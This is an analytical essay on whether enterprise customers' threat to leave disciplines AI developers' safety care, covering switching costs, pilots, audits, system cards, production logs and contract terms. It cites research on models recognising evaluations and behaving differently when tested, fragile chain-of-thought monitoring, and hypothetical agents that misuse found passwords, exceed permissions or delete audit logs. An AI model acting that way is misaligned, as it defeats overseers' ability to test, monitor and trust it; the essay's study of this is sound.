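A company that uses models from three developers can't necessarily swap one for another. If a bank reads loan files with one model and answers staff questions with a second, it has never used the second on loan files. To switch, it would have to rewrite its instructions, rerun its old test cases and persuade its risk officers. Wang and colleagues say that switching costs are rising, citing the many OpenAI customers who still run older models that they adopted early and that "work well enough". This is fairly weak support, since a customer might keep an old model because the job is easy. By contrast, 75 per cent of Anthropic's customers in the survey were using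 one of its newest models.

Buying through a cloud platform makes the administrative part of switching easier. Google Cloud sells Claude beside Google's own Gemini, so its customers can change models without finding a new supplier. But developers have a strong incentive to make the technical part harder. An analyst at the investment research firm Morningstar, interviewed in its *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, thinks Anthropic has to become so deeply integrated into its clients' work that switching would be almost impossible.

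Such integration could either weaken or strengthen the developer's incentive to take care. High switching costs make a customer slower to leave after a lapse, which lowers q. But they also make the customer less likely to leave for any other reason, so the developer can expect to keep each account longer and has more to lose from a lapse. Which effect is larger depends on how often customers would otherwise leave for those other reasons.

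### Leaving for reasons unrelated to care

Suppose that each quarter there is a 5 per cent chance that the bank will leave for a reason the developer's care can't affect, such as a merger or a cheaper rival, on top of the 3 per cent chance already included in δ. The discount factor then falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the multiplier falls from 19 to about 9.3. The future value of the account to the developer falls from $38 million to $18.5 million. If the bank catches and punishes half of all lapses, the largest temptation the developer will resist falls from $19 million to about $9.3 million. For the developer to turn down a saving of $1 million, q must now be at least 0.054, up from 0.026.

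Switching costs high enough to remove the extra 5 per cent would restore the account's value to $38 million, but they would strengthen the incentive overall only if q, the chance that the bank punishes a lapse, stayed above about 0.24. If integration made the bank so dependent that it punished one lapse in ten instead of one in two, the limit would fall to $3.8 million, well below the $9.3 million limit with easier exit.

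An extra 5 per cent is a pessimistic assumption by PitchBook's figures. It would mean that about 28 per cent of customers leave in a year, while PitchBook's estimate for OpenAI seems to imply 12 per cent. The assumption is more reasonable if δ covers customers moving work elsewhere as well as closing their accounts, because companies had several reasons to move work in 2026.

Cost is one reason enterprise customers may leave a developer. An AI consultant told Axios in June that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, told Axios that the risk of enterprises switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating", and that some freely available models were as good. Developers respond by cutting prices, which keeps customers but reduces the rent from each. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered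 revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Customers also move work to whichever model is best. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which is better at a given task. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions the data-retention terms on Claude Fable. This is a commentator's reading of one quarter, and he notes that some people attribute the slowdown to the season. If he is right, a developer could take every precaution its customers asked for and still lose their work to a more capable model.

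Other customers build a substitute. The coding company Cursor based its own model, Composer 2.5, on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which publishes its models for others to adapt. A customer that does this gains control over its costs and the model's behaviour, and the developer it was buying from has less future business to protect.

Developers sometimes give customers a reason to leave by competing with them. In June 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners* reported that partners and customers increasingly feared Anthropic's power and its launch of apps that competed with theirs. Spellbook moved its spending elsewhere after Anthropic entered the contract-review market with Claude for Legal. The case is good evidence that a customer will carry out a threat to leave when a developer's conduct hurts it, but no evidence that it would do the same over harm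 to others, since Spellbook was protecting its own sales.

A government can also interrupt the relationship. In June 2026 a US government order led to the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, and even satisfied customers could not keep it. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected the company and the administration to settle their dispute within 48 hours and then repeat it six weeks later. He thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model, and that foreign customers might move towards domestic models, though Europe had no real alternative of its own. Such an order puts thousands of accounts at risk on the same day. If greater care would make these orders less likely, the developer has a reason to take it, but that reason comes from the government rather than from customers.

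Sometimes the developer ends the relationship. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate doesn't separate dangerous uses from purely commercial breaches. But when a rule protects people outside the contract, enforcing it can lose the developer a paying customer, so in such cases the wish to keep customers works against safety.

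### Minimum spending and the wait for renewal

The multi-year contracts that Anthropic wants would remove much of this uncertainty. A bank with a binding minimum spend can't leave over price or for a better rival, so the developer can count on its payments. But the bank also can't leave over a safety lapse, so its threat to leave has no force until the contract is up for renewal.

Suppose the bank has just begun a three-year contract whose minimum covers all its spending, and that it would certainly notice any lapse and refuse to renew because of it. If the developer skips the promised tests this quarter, it will still receive the next 11 payments. It risks only the profit after that, which is worth about $30 million today, compared with $38 million without the contract.

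The delay does limited damage. A larger problem is that the bank can refuse to renew only once. After the first lapse the developer has lost the renewal, so it might as well skip the tests in every remaining quarter. Twelve quarterly savings of g, discounted at 2 per cent a quarter, are worth about 10.8g. The developer will take care throughout the contract only if that sum is no more than $30 million, so g can be no more than about $2.8 million a quarter. Without the minimum, and with the same certain detection, it would have forgone a saving of up to $38 million.

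A bank can do better by judging the developer on its conduct over the whole contract instead of giving up on it after one failure, because the developer then still has something to gain by improving. Any spending above the minimum also helps, because the bank can withdraw it in the week it discovers a lapse and restore it once the tests resume. A bank that commits to only half its expected usage presumably gets a smaller discount, but it can still reduce the developer's revenue before the third year.

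The discount also lowers the rent on each token, so the developer has less to lose at renewal unless the bank uses more tokens. A buyer might reasonably accept this in exchange for a guaranteed price, but it should put more of what it wants into the written terms because its informal threat not to renew is weaker.

### When another customer is waiting

The relationship rent, π, depends largely on whether the developer has another use for the computing capacity a departing customer frees.

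Suppose the bank pays $3 million a quarter and costs $1 million to serve. If the developer can turn off the machines and save that $1 million when the bank leaves, π is $2 million, as before. If instead every machine is busy and a retailer on the waiting list would pay $2.8 million for the same capacity, the developer loses only $200,000 a quarter when the bank leaves. With δ at 0.95, the largest temptation the developer resists when detection is certain falls from $38 million to $3.8 million, even though the bank's payments and monitoring are unchanged.

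Demand for Claude grew quickly enough in 2026 to make this a practical concern. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the number of customers spending at an annual rate above $1 million rose from 500 in February to more than 1,000 by early April. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, or about $2.4 million for every hour of a quarter. At that pace, growth would cover the loss of the bank's $3 million account in about 75 minutes.

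Fast growth alone doesn't make π small. A developer with enough capacity to serve everyone would have won the new customers anyway, so their profit doesn't replace the bank's. The bank's departure makes room for another customer only if the developer would otherwise have had to turn that customer away.

Anthropic appears to have been close to that position. Franzen reports that it has in the past sought more computing capacity than cloud providers would supply. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* mentions recent usage limits that frustrated many of its customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on computing under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year agreements.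 A developer that rents extra machines at a premium can give some of them up when a customer leaves, which also softens the loss. These reports don't show how many customers, if any, Anthropic turned away, so the size of the effect on π is unknown.

The position could reverse if demand fell short of the computing capacity Anthropic has bought. Its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion in the November amendment, and it owes much of its cloud spending whether or not customers use the capacity. The company expects its growth rate to decline. If machines sat idle, losing the bank would save nothing on computing, because the developer would have to pay for them anyway. The whole $3 million bill would then count as rent, and the largest temptation the developer resisted would be $57 million, provided the price held. Competition for scarce customers would probably push the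 price down, but a bank that found a lapse could expect a much quicker answer than it would have received while the retailer was waiting.

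## What buyers can observe

A bank can punish only the lapses it discovers. The detection probability, q, has so far been an assumed number, but its real value depends on what a customer can see before and after buying.

The table covers each step of the bank's purchase, from the first pilot to renewal. It shows who examines what and which of the four qualities the step can reveal: reliability, data handling, conduct in the customer's systems, and dispositions that harm others.

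| Step | Who examines what | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | The buyer's staff run the model on a sample of their own work | Reliability, and conduct if the pilot lets the model take actions |
| Questionnaire | The buyer's security team reads the developer's answers | Data handling, and what the model has permission to do |
| Certification | An outside auditor checks the developer's controls and management | Mainly data handling, and whether the service stays available |
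| Safety report | The developer tests its own model and publishes results | Some dispositions, under test conditions |
| Production logs | The buyer's staff and software check real tasks | Reliability and conduct |
| Renewal | The buyer weighs the year's record and retests rivals | Reliability and conduct |

### The pilot

AI Time Journal's *How to Choose an LLM Vendor in 2026* (2026), a short guide for technology executives, recommends testing every candidate on 100 to 300 items from the buyer's real work. Performance on those items makes up 30 per cent of the suggested score. The rest covers price, data terms, reliability, where the model can run and how often the developer retires old versions. The guide mentions "safety behavior" as something to look for in a model that writes to the public, but gives it no separate weight in the score. A buyer that followed this advice would learn almost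 nothing about a model's dispositions, though it would learn a good deal about reliability. The guide is only one trade website's advice, so it is weak evidence of what most companies do.

Suppose the bank runs a larger pilot, testing the model on 10,000 old loan files without a failure. If the model fails on a fraction p of such files, the chance of a clean pilot is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 0.03 per cent. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 pilots out of 100, so the bank can rule out such rates with 95 per cent confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same limit, so a clean run on 300 items rules out only failure rates above about 1 per cent.

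If the bank then gives the model 10 million tasks, a failure rate of 0.03 per cent would produce 3,000 failures. To show with the same confidence that it should expect no more than one failure in 10 million tasks, the bank would need a pilot of about 30 million tasks without a failure. Whether 3,000 failures are acceptable depends on their kind, since the bank could tolerate 3,000 misread postcodes but not 3,000 letters that disclose one client's debts to another.

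The calculation also assumes that the pilot files resemble the later work, because a clean pilot puts a limit on failures only under the conditions it includes. Suppose a model acting as an agent will use an administrator's password whenever it comes across one, and that one live task in 50,000 contains such a password. The bank runs its pilot on closed files in a sealed test system with no passwords. The model would pass that pilot however many files the bank added, and then misuse a password about 200 times in 10 million live tasks. Even if the bank drew its 10,000 pilot tasks at random from live work, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none of them contained a password.

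### The security questionnaire

The bank's security team next asks about things that a pilot can't show. GovRAMP, which vets cloud products for American public bodies, published a list of such questions in August 2026, titled *Asking Your Providers About AI*. The list includes whether the developer trains on the agency's data, how long the developer keeps that data and how the agency can independently confirm the answers. It also covers whether the model can only read and summarise or can take actions, and whether a person has to confirm the important ones. Other questions are about audit logs, notice before the model changes and the option to stay on an older version.

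These are good questions about data handling, and the ones about permissions are relevant to the model's conduct in the agency's systems. But a model's permissions don't show how it tends to use them. Two items on the list address this most closely: a question about "known risks or limitations" and a request for the model card, a developer's summary of what a model is for and how it performed in tests. An agency could learn about a dangerous tendency from these if the developer already knew of it and wrote it down.

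The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a much longer questionnaire. It has 320 questions to accompany 247 control objectives, or safeguards that a company should have in place, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). Developers can use it to assess themselves, and buyers can use it to assess developers. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as a sample question and leaves space for the developer to justify its answer with evidence.

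The Alliance also publishes instructions for auditors who check these safeguards, and they go further than GovRAMP's list. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to confirm that the developer regularly has testers attack the model. The testers should look for "excessive agency", which broadly means that a model takes actions nobody intended. Auditors should also examine how the model refuses requests and whether the developer tells customers about the limits on using it as an agent.

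One item, under a heading about running AI tools in isolation, comes closest to dispositions. It requires the auditor to evaluate the developer's "alignment testing processes", meaning how the developer checks that a model behaves as intended. This evidence about dispositions is indirect, because the auditor judges whether the developer tests sensibly, and the item specifies no test that a model has to pass. The 13 controls on model security mostly protect the model from other people, through measures such as scanning its files for malicious code and signing each version so that nobody can swap it for another.

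"Alignment" can also mean something narrower in these documents. *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, a chapter of a security standard from the software security group OWASP, calls for an "alignment test suite" made up of hostile prompts, attempts to get around the model's refusals and checks for forbidden content. A supplier that runs such a suite will learn how often the model gives in to a malicious user, but not whether, with no malicious user involved, the model would break into another company's network to finish a task.

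The Cloud Security Alliance evidently sees a gap here too. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026), an opinion piece, concedes that the existing controls don't yet fully address autonomous behaviour. The Alliance has announced that it is extending them to cover "loss of human oversight" and "uncontrolled system behavior", with funding from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. According to the timetable for its *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, experts will draft the controls through 2026 and 2027, test them in pilot audits during 2027 and finish in December 2027. A bank buying in late 2026 can't yet ask a developer for the audit results.

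### Certificates

A bank can't send its own inspectors to every supplier, so it relies on auditors. The most familiar document is a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* lists the five subjects such a report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The audit firm Linford & Co suggests asking a company that offers AI services who can reach the data, how the company destroys it and what stops someone from changing the code without permission. It also suggests asking whether anyone oversees the system's learning to keep it in line with its original objective, but that question is again about supervision.

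A SOC 2 auditor assesses a company's controls against the commitments the company itself has made. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, covers the platform on which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, runs its tests. The auditor examines whether METR had designed suitable controls, as of 1 August 2025, to meet its own "service commitments". A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. If a developer has made no commitment about how its model treats strangers, the auditor has nothing to examine on that subject.

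Auditors acknowledge this limit. *Can We Truly Audit AI?*, by LBMC, another audit firm, explains that an outside auditor can give reasonable assurance about the controls around a generative model's development and use, but not about the model's output.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. When auditors certify a developer under it, they have found that the developer manages risk in an orderly way. Such a developer is probably more likely to notice a dangerous disposition in a model, but two developers with equally orderly management could still train very different models.

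Certificates also vary in who did the checking. The Cloud Security Alliance keeps a public register in which companies assess themselves at Level 1 and undergo an independent assessment at Level 2, according to its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. The Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows ISO/IEC 42001 at Level 2. Its *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) shows a Level 1 self-assessment on the general cloud questionnaire, which has yes-or-no questions and wasn't written for AI. A buyer that checked only that both companies were on the register would miss this difference.

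The reliability of even an independent audit depends on the auditor. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants warn that the push for quick, high-volume reports may reduce quality and objectivity.

The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, is taking comments on new SOC 2 criteria until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects the criteria to cover technologies such as AI. The Institute has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification for AI systems and agents, which *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes as a review of "business risk". That term clearly covers an agent that deletes a customer's records, but it may not cover one that helps a stranger make a weapon unless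 somebody can sue.

### The developer's safety report

The best evidence about a model's dispositions usually comes from its developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports, often called system cards, with their major models. These describe tests for behaviors such as deceiving users or giving dangerous help, and they can cover situations the bank would never have thought to include in a pilot.

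But the bank can't easily check what it reads. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) describes a safeguard that, in June 2026, let Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 block sensitive requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and that its testers had found no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards generally. Forrester points out that customers depend on this safeguard but don't operate it, since Anthropic sets its sensitivity. If Anthropic quietly loosened it, a bank that uses the model only to read loan files might never send a request that revealed the change.

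A harder problem, which affects honest developers too, is that a test shows how a model acts when it is being tested, and models have become good at recognising tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), researchers trained OpenAI models not to break rules covertly. The models then did so much less often, but part of the improvement may have come from their growing awareness of the tests, because they also misbehaved less when they believed someone was evaluating them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an expert panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warned that it had become more common for models to tell tests from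 real use.

These findings weaken the inference from a good test result to good conduct later. They don't show that published results are generally wrong, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. They also apply to the bank's pilot, since a batch of closed loan files with known outcomes could look a lot like a test. If the model acts differently in a test, a larger pilot gives the bank a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when tested, not of how it will behave in use.

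Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is another way to learn about their dispositions. For example, a model may write that it intends to hide an error. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring this reasoning but calls the method fragile. Some misbehaviour leaves no trace in the written reasoning, and later training methods could make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Customers are less able than developers to use this method because they often see only a summary of the reasoning.

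### Production logs

Defenders of customer pressure can fairly reply that buyers keep collecting evidence after the pilot. A bank that runs 10 million tasks a year collects a thousand times as much evidence as it did from its 10,000-file pilot. If the model makes a certain mistake once in 100,000 tasks, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pilot misses it, but it will happen about 100 times in the first year of use. This evidence also comes from real work, so it matters less if the model behaves differently in tests.

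This evidence is strongest where a failure causes trouble for someone who will report it. An applicant whose income the model misread will complain when the bank refuses the loan. An engineer will notice a missing audit log, and a security system will record that an agent tried to open a folder it wasn't authorized to open. If errors double in the week after a version change, the bank will have a fairly good idea of the cause. Over a year of heavy use, q could be high for frequent mistakes and for visible misconduct in the bank's own systems.

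Other failures can go unnoticed in the logs. If the model misjudges a loan in a plausible way, the bank may approve it and learn of the mistake years later, or never. Staff also can't read everything. If they check 1 per cent of the 10 million tasks at random, and the model has tampered with a record in ten of them, the chance that they have read even one of the ten is under 10 per cent.

Software can check every task, but it raises false alarms. Suppose a monitoring program flags 99 per cent of misconduct and 0.1 per cent of harmless tasks. If 100 of the 10 million tasks involve misconduct, it will flag 99 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. About one alarm in 100 will be real, and the people who investigate alarms will soon come to expect false ones.

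Because checking costs money, a customer that has had no trouble is tempted to check less. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game between users and developers. One kind of user checks every round until it has seen enough safe rounds in a row, then checks only occasionally. If it checks the first 10 of 100 rounds and then one round in ten on average, it pays for about 19 checks instead of 100. A user that never checks does better still as long as developers happen to be safe, but if most users stop checking, an unsafe developer can keep its customers.

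In the researchers' model, safe, widely used AI lasts only if customers can still afford occasional checks and an outside penalty for unsafe conduct exceeds the extra cost of safety. Customers' vigilance is therefore necessary but not enough. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that any customer who pays for a check learns whether the developer was safe.

The bank's logs don't show harm that the model does while working for other customers. The developer might spot it by looking across all its customers, but only if it is allowed to keep their data, which many customers resist. Even after ten million ordinary tasks, the bank knows no more than it did after the pilot about how the model behaves under a condition that hasn't yet arisen.

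### Renewal and the cost of punishing bad luck

By the time its contract is up for renewal, a bank has a year of logs and complaints, and can repeat its original pilot with rival models. Forrester advises companies renewing their security software to demand a 12-to-24-month plan for how the vendor will adopt the most capable models. For new purchases, it recommends having vendors disclose precisely which models a product uses, where data flows and what guardrails apply. A vendor can switch models overnight, so without this information a company may be relying on a model it has never assessed.

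The bank then has to decide what a bad record means, because results depend partly on the developer's care and partly on luck. Economists call this imperfect monitoring. Suppose that developers skip the tests they promised in one quarter out of ten, and that a bad run of results occurs in half of these careless quarters and 5 per cent of careful ones. Of 1,000 quarters, the 100 careless ones produce 50 bad runs and the 900 careful ones produce 45. If the bank left after every bad run, it would be leaving a developer that had been careful that quarter in 45 cases out of 95. Each time, it would have to pay to switch to a supplier that might be no more careful.

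The better the threat of losing accounts works, the less likely it is that a bad run was caused by carelessness. If the threat made every developer careful, every bad run would be bad luck, and a bank that understood this would see no point in leaving. But if developers knew the bank would stay, they would have no reason to be careful. For the threat to work, the bank must sometimes be willing to leave a supplier that has probably done nothing wrong.

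A buyer can reduce the risk of punishing a developer for bad luck by judging its results over a longer period. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) compared three changes that seem to make the future matter more: a lower interest rate, more frequent decisions and quicker reports of results. When partners can see each other's conduct perfectly, the three changes are equivalent and all help cooperation. When they can't, a lower interest rate still helps, but the other two make cooperation harder once the interest rate is low. A short period provides little evidence, so partners who judge each one separately are mostly responding to luck. If they let evidence build up, they can punish only when luck is unlikely to explain the results.

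The earlier example used these chances of a bad run. In it, the bank left after any bad quarter, and the developer resisted a temptation of up to about $8.8 million. Under that rule, a careful developer has an 18.5 per cent chance of losing the account within a year.

Suppose the bank instead reviews all four quarters together at the end of the year and leaves only if at least two were bad. A careful developer's chance of losing the account falls to 1.4 per cent a year, while a developer that is careless all year has a 69 per cent chance of losing it. Because a careful developer now expects to keep the account much longer, the account's future value to it just after a review is about $36 million, compared with $19.5 million under the stricter rule.

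The patient rule is a weaker deterrent against a single lapse. Under it, skipping the tests in one quarter raises the chance of losing the account only from 1.4 to 7.5 per cent, which is enough to deter the developer if skipping them saves up to about $1.9 million. If skipping the tests saves $1 million, both rules deter it, and the patient rule avoids nearly all the mistaken departures. If it saves $5 million, only the strict rule deters it.

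Waiting for more evidence makes sense only when the existing evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the bank's model shows one client's file to another client. If this happens a hundred times more often with careless developers than with careful ones, the bank learns little by waiting for a second case.

The calculation also assumes that the developer doesn't know its score during the year. If it knew that the first three quarters had gone well, it could skip the fourth quarter's tests, since it can't lose the account over one bad quarter. In the 1991 model, neither partner sees the results until the end of each reporting period. A bank can't withhold the results that long, because it has to report errors to get them fixed, and the developer can count the complaints.

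Model updates also limit what buyers can learn from past mistakes. AI Time Journal advises buyers to budget for at least one forced move to a newer model per supplier each year, so the model that made January's mistakes may be gone before the bank reviews them. Those mistakes would then be poor evidence about the model offered at renewal, but they would still be evidence of how carefully the developer tests its releases.

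## What the written contract covers

A bank that catches a lapse can take its business elsewhere or make a legal claim. The claim can succeed only if the developer broke a written promise and the bank can prove it to an outsider. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish standard terms for business customers. A bank paying $3 million a quarter could negotiate changes, usually in private, but it would start from these terms.

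The table compares the main clauses and shows which of the four qualities each one protects. Anthropic's clauses come from its *Commercial Terms of Service* and its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). OpenAI's come from its May 2025 services agreement, which it replaced in January 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the same bar on indirect damages from the newer version, and its automated summary gives the same liability cap. Google's uptime promise comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Online Inference Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, and the other Google entries rely on ConductAtlas's automated summary of the October 2026 Google Cloud terms.

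| Clause | Main terms | Quality it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | Google Cloud promises 99.5 per cent a month, with credits if it falls short; Anthropic and OpenAI set no figure | Reliability |
| Data use and retention | Anthropic and OpenAI don't train models on customers' content unless the customer agrees, and delete it within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions | Data handling |
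| Security | Anthropic promises "reasonable and appropriate" measures; OpenAI lets customers leave if it materially weakens its own | Data handling |
| Copyright | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google defend customers against some claims | One disposition, copying protected work |
| Liability | Anthropic and OpenAI pay no more than the last 12 months' fees, with exceptions | None; it limits the remedy for all four |
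| Outputs | Anthropic disclaims accuracy; OpenAI promises only that the service will match its documentation | Reliability, weakly |
| Changes and retirement | OpenAI gives notice of updates that materially reduce the service; Google gives 12 months' notice before ending a service, according to ConductAtlas | Reliability |
| Incident notice | Anthropic reports breaches of personal data within 48 hours | Data handling |
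| Audit | Anthropic allows audits of its data protection at the customer's expense; OpenAI shares an outside auditor's report once a year on request | Data handling |

### Uptime

A service-level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract that sets measurable performance targets and the remedy for missing them. Under Google's SLA, a customer can claim back 10 per cent of its monthly bill if uptime falls below 99.5 per cent, 25 per cent if it falls below 99 per cent and 50 per cent if it falls below 95 per cent. The 99.5 per cent target allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. The customer has to claim within 30 days and supply log files showing when the service was down. The refund is a credit towards later bills and is the only remedy for missing the target.

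Google counts the service as down only when more than 5 per cent of valid requests return a server error for at least five minutes in a row. A model that answered every request but misread every loan file would still have 100 per cent uptime. Google can promise uptime because a computer can count error codes, but counting misread loan files requires knowing the right answers.

Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes the company's standard service as having "best-effort availability". Anthropic now offers its tier with a 99.5 per cent uptime target only to customers with existing commitments. *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts*, by the consultancy Redress Compliance, notes that OpenAI's standard enterprise agreement has no published uptime SLA either.

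According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported availability of around 99.05 per cent over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. If the outages were spread evenly, a bank paying $1 million a month could have claimed $100,000 for each month under Google's terms, but nothing under Anthropic's standard terms. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, so many customers evidently tolerated the outages because they wanted the model.

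A bank can also buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic isn't responsible for those platforms, so the bank would have to get any uptime promise from the cloud provider.

### Data handling

Developers make their firmest promises about data. OpenAI's agreement normally bars claims for indirect losses such as lost profits, but allows them if OpenAI breaches its security or confidentiality duties. If a leak drove away the bank's clients, the bank could claim the lost profits, up to the 12-month cap. It could not claim lost profits if the clients left because the model gave them bad advice, unless OpenAI had acted wilfully or with gross negligence.

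Anthropic reserves the right to override a customer's zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement for safety reasons, to protect people outside the contract. It can designate a powerful model as a "Covered Model" and keep customers' prompts and outputs for review. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5 and its successors, and sets the minimum retention at 30 days because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Eligible customers can temporarily keep ZDR for their internal applications while Anthropic introduces a system that stores the data in their own cloud.

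Anthropic must report an incident within 48 hours only when a breach of its own security exposes personal data. The duty wouldn't apply if an agent deleted the bank's audit log, or broke into a stranger's network while working for another customer, because neither would be a breach of Anthropic's security. The bank also has an audit right, but it may use the results only to satisfy its regulators or to check that Anthropic is complying with the data addendum.

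OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also makes it harder for customers to warn one another. The audit reports are confidential, and neither side may make a public statement about the relationship without the other's written permission. The manufacturers Macaulay studied punished bad suppliers partly by telling other buyers why they had left. A bank might still tell other customers privately, but it couldn't announce that it had left OpenAI over a safety lapse without OpenAI's permission.

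### Copyright

Copyright infringement is the only harm to outsiders for which developers accept large liability. If a novelist sues the bank over text that Claude wrote, Anthropic will defend the bank and pay the judgment, and the 12-month cap doesn't apply. Anthropic won't pay if the bank altered the text or should have known that it infringed copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contains a similar indemnity, which customers lose if they switched off a relevant filter or safety feature. Google's indemnity applies automatically, but only to the services on Google Cloud's list.

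A model's disposition to copy protected work harms people other than the customer. Developers probably indemnify customers against this harm because a novelist whose work is copied can sue the customer, which gives buyers a strong reason to ask for protection. A court can also compare the two texts to decide whether one copies the other. By contrast, if a model helps one customer's user build a weapon, the victims have no claim against a bank that is also a customer, so the bank has no reason to ask the developer for an indemnity.

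The developers promise to pay if a claim succeeds, but not that their models won't copy. The parties therefore don't have to specify how the models should behave, and the developers still have a reason to train them not to copy.

### No promise about what an agent will do

A bank that uses agents would like a promise that they won't exceed the permissions it has granted. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard terms contain one. Anthropic provides its service "as is" and makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. OpenAI's terms, updated on 13 November 2026, make customers who use its personal agents, called dots, or "related agentic features" responsible for the actions these take on their behalf and for providing oversight suited to the task. According to ConductAtlas, in October 2026 Google extended its restrictions on customers, and their duty to compensate Google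 for breaches, to cover AI agents.

OpenAI's promise that the service will match its documentation might give customers an indirect way to hold it responsible for an agent's behavior. If the documentation stated that an agent always stays within its permissions, a customer could argue that OpenAI broke the promise when an agent exceeded them. But OpenAI could reply that the customer had accepted responsibility for the agent, and the service terms prevail where they conflict with the main agreement.

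If Claude deleted the bank's audit log, the bank would first have to spend 45 days trying to settle informally. It could then go to arbitration, in San Francisco if it was an American bank. It would struggle to name a promise that Anthropic had broken. Even if it found one, Anthropic's terms exclude compensation for lost data and lost business, and the bank could recover no more than its last 12 months' fees.

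The lack of a written safety promise can also make it more expensive to leave. Anthropic's standard terms let the customer leave at any time by giving notice. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer that leaves early because of a material breach does not owe the rest of any minimum spend. A safety lapse that broke no written promise would not be a breach, so a customer that left over it would still owe the money.

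Making customers responsible for their agents gives them some reason to care about harm to strangers. OpenAI's customers have to compensate it for third-party claims related to the applications they build. If a bank's agent damaged a stranger's computers and the stranger sued OpenAI, the bank could end up paying. The bank would then want a safer model for its own work, but it would pay nothing if the same model did the same damage while working for another customer.

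Anthropic also uses its standard terms to keep unwritten promises out of arbitration. The terms supersede all other understandings about the service and disclaim any implied warranty arising from "course of dealing or performance, or trade use". These phrases refer to the parties' established habits and the customs of a trade, from which a court might otherwise infer a promise. If Anthropic had told the bank that it would test every new version on loan documents, and had done so for years, the bank probably still couldn't enforce that promise, and Anthropic's only incentive to keep it would be the value of the bank's account.

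### Why dispositions are hard to put in a contract

The bank and the developer could write a clause about the agent's conduct in the bank's own systems. The bank's records would show which folders the agent had permission to enter and which it had entered, and an arbitrator could compare the two. No developer would promise zero breaches, but it could promise a maximum rate. At one permission breach per 100,000 tasks, the bank should expect no more than about 100 breaches in its 10 million tasks a year. If the developer were only just meeting that rate, 130 or more breaches would occur in fewer than one year in 400, so a count of 130 would be strong evidence that the developer had broken its promise.

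Promising a maximum failure rate doesn't work for rare failures. If the promised rate were one in 100 million, a developer that kept its promise would still have a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one breach during the year. A single breach would therefore prove little to an arbitrator, however much damage it did.

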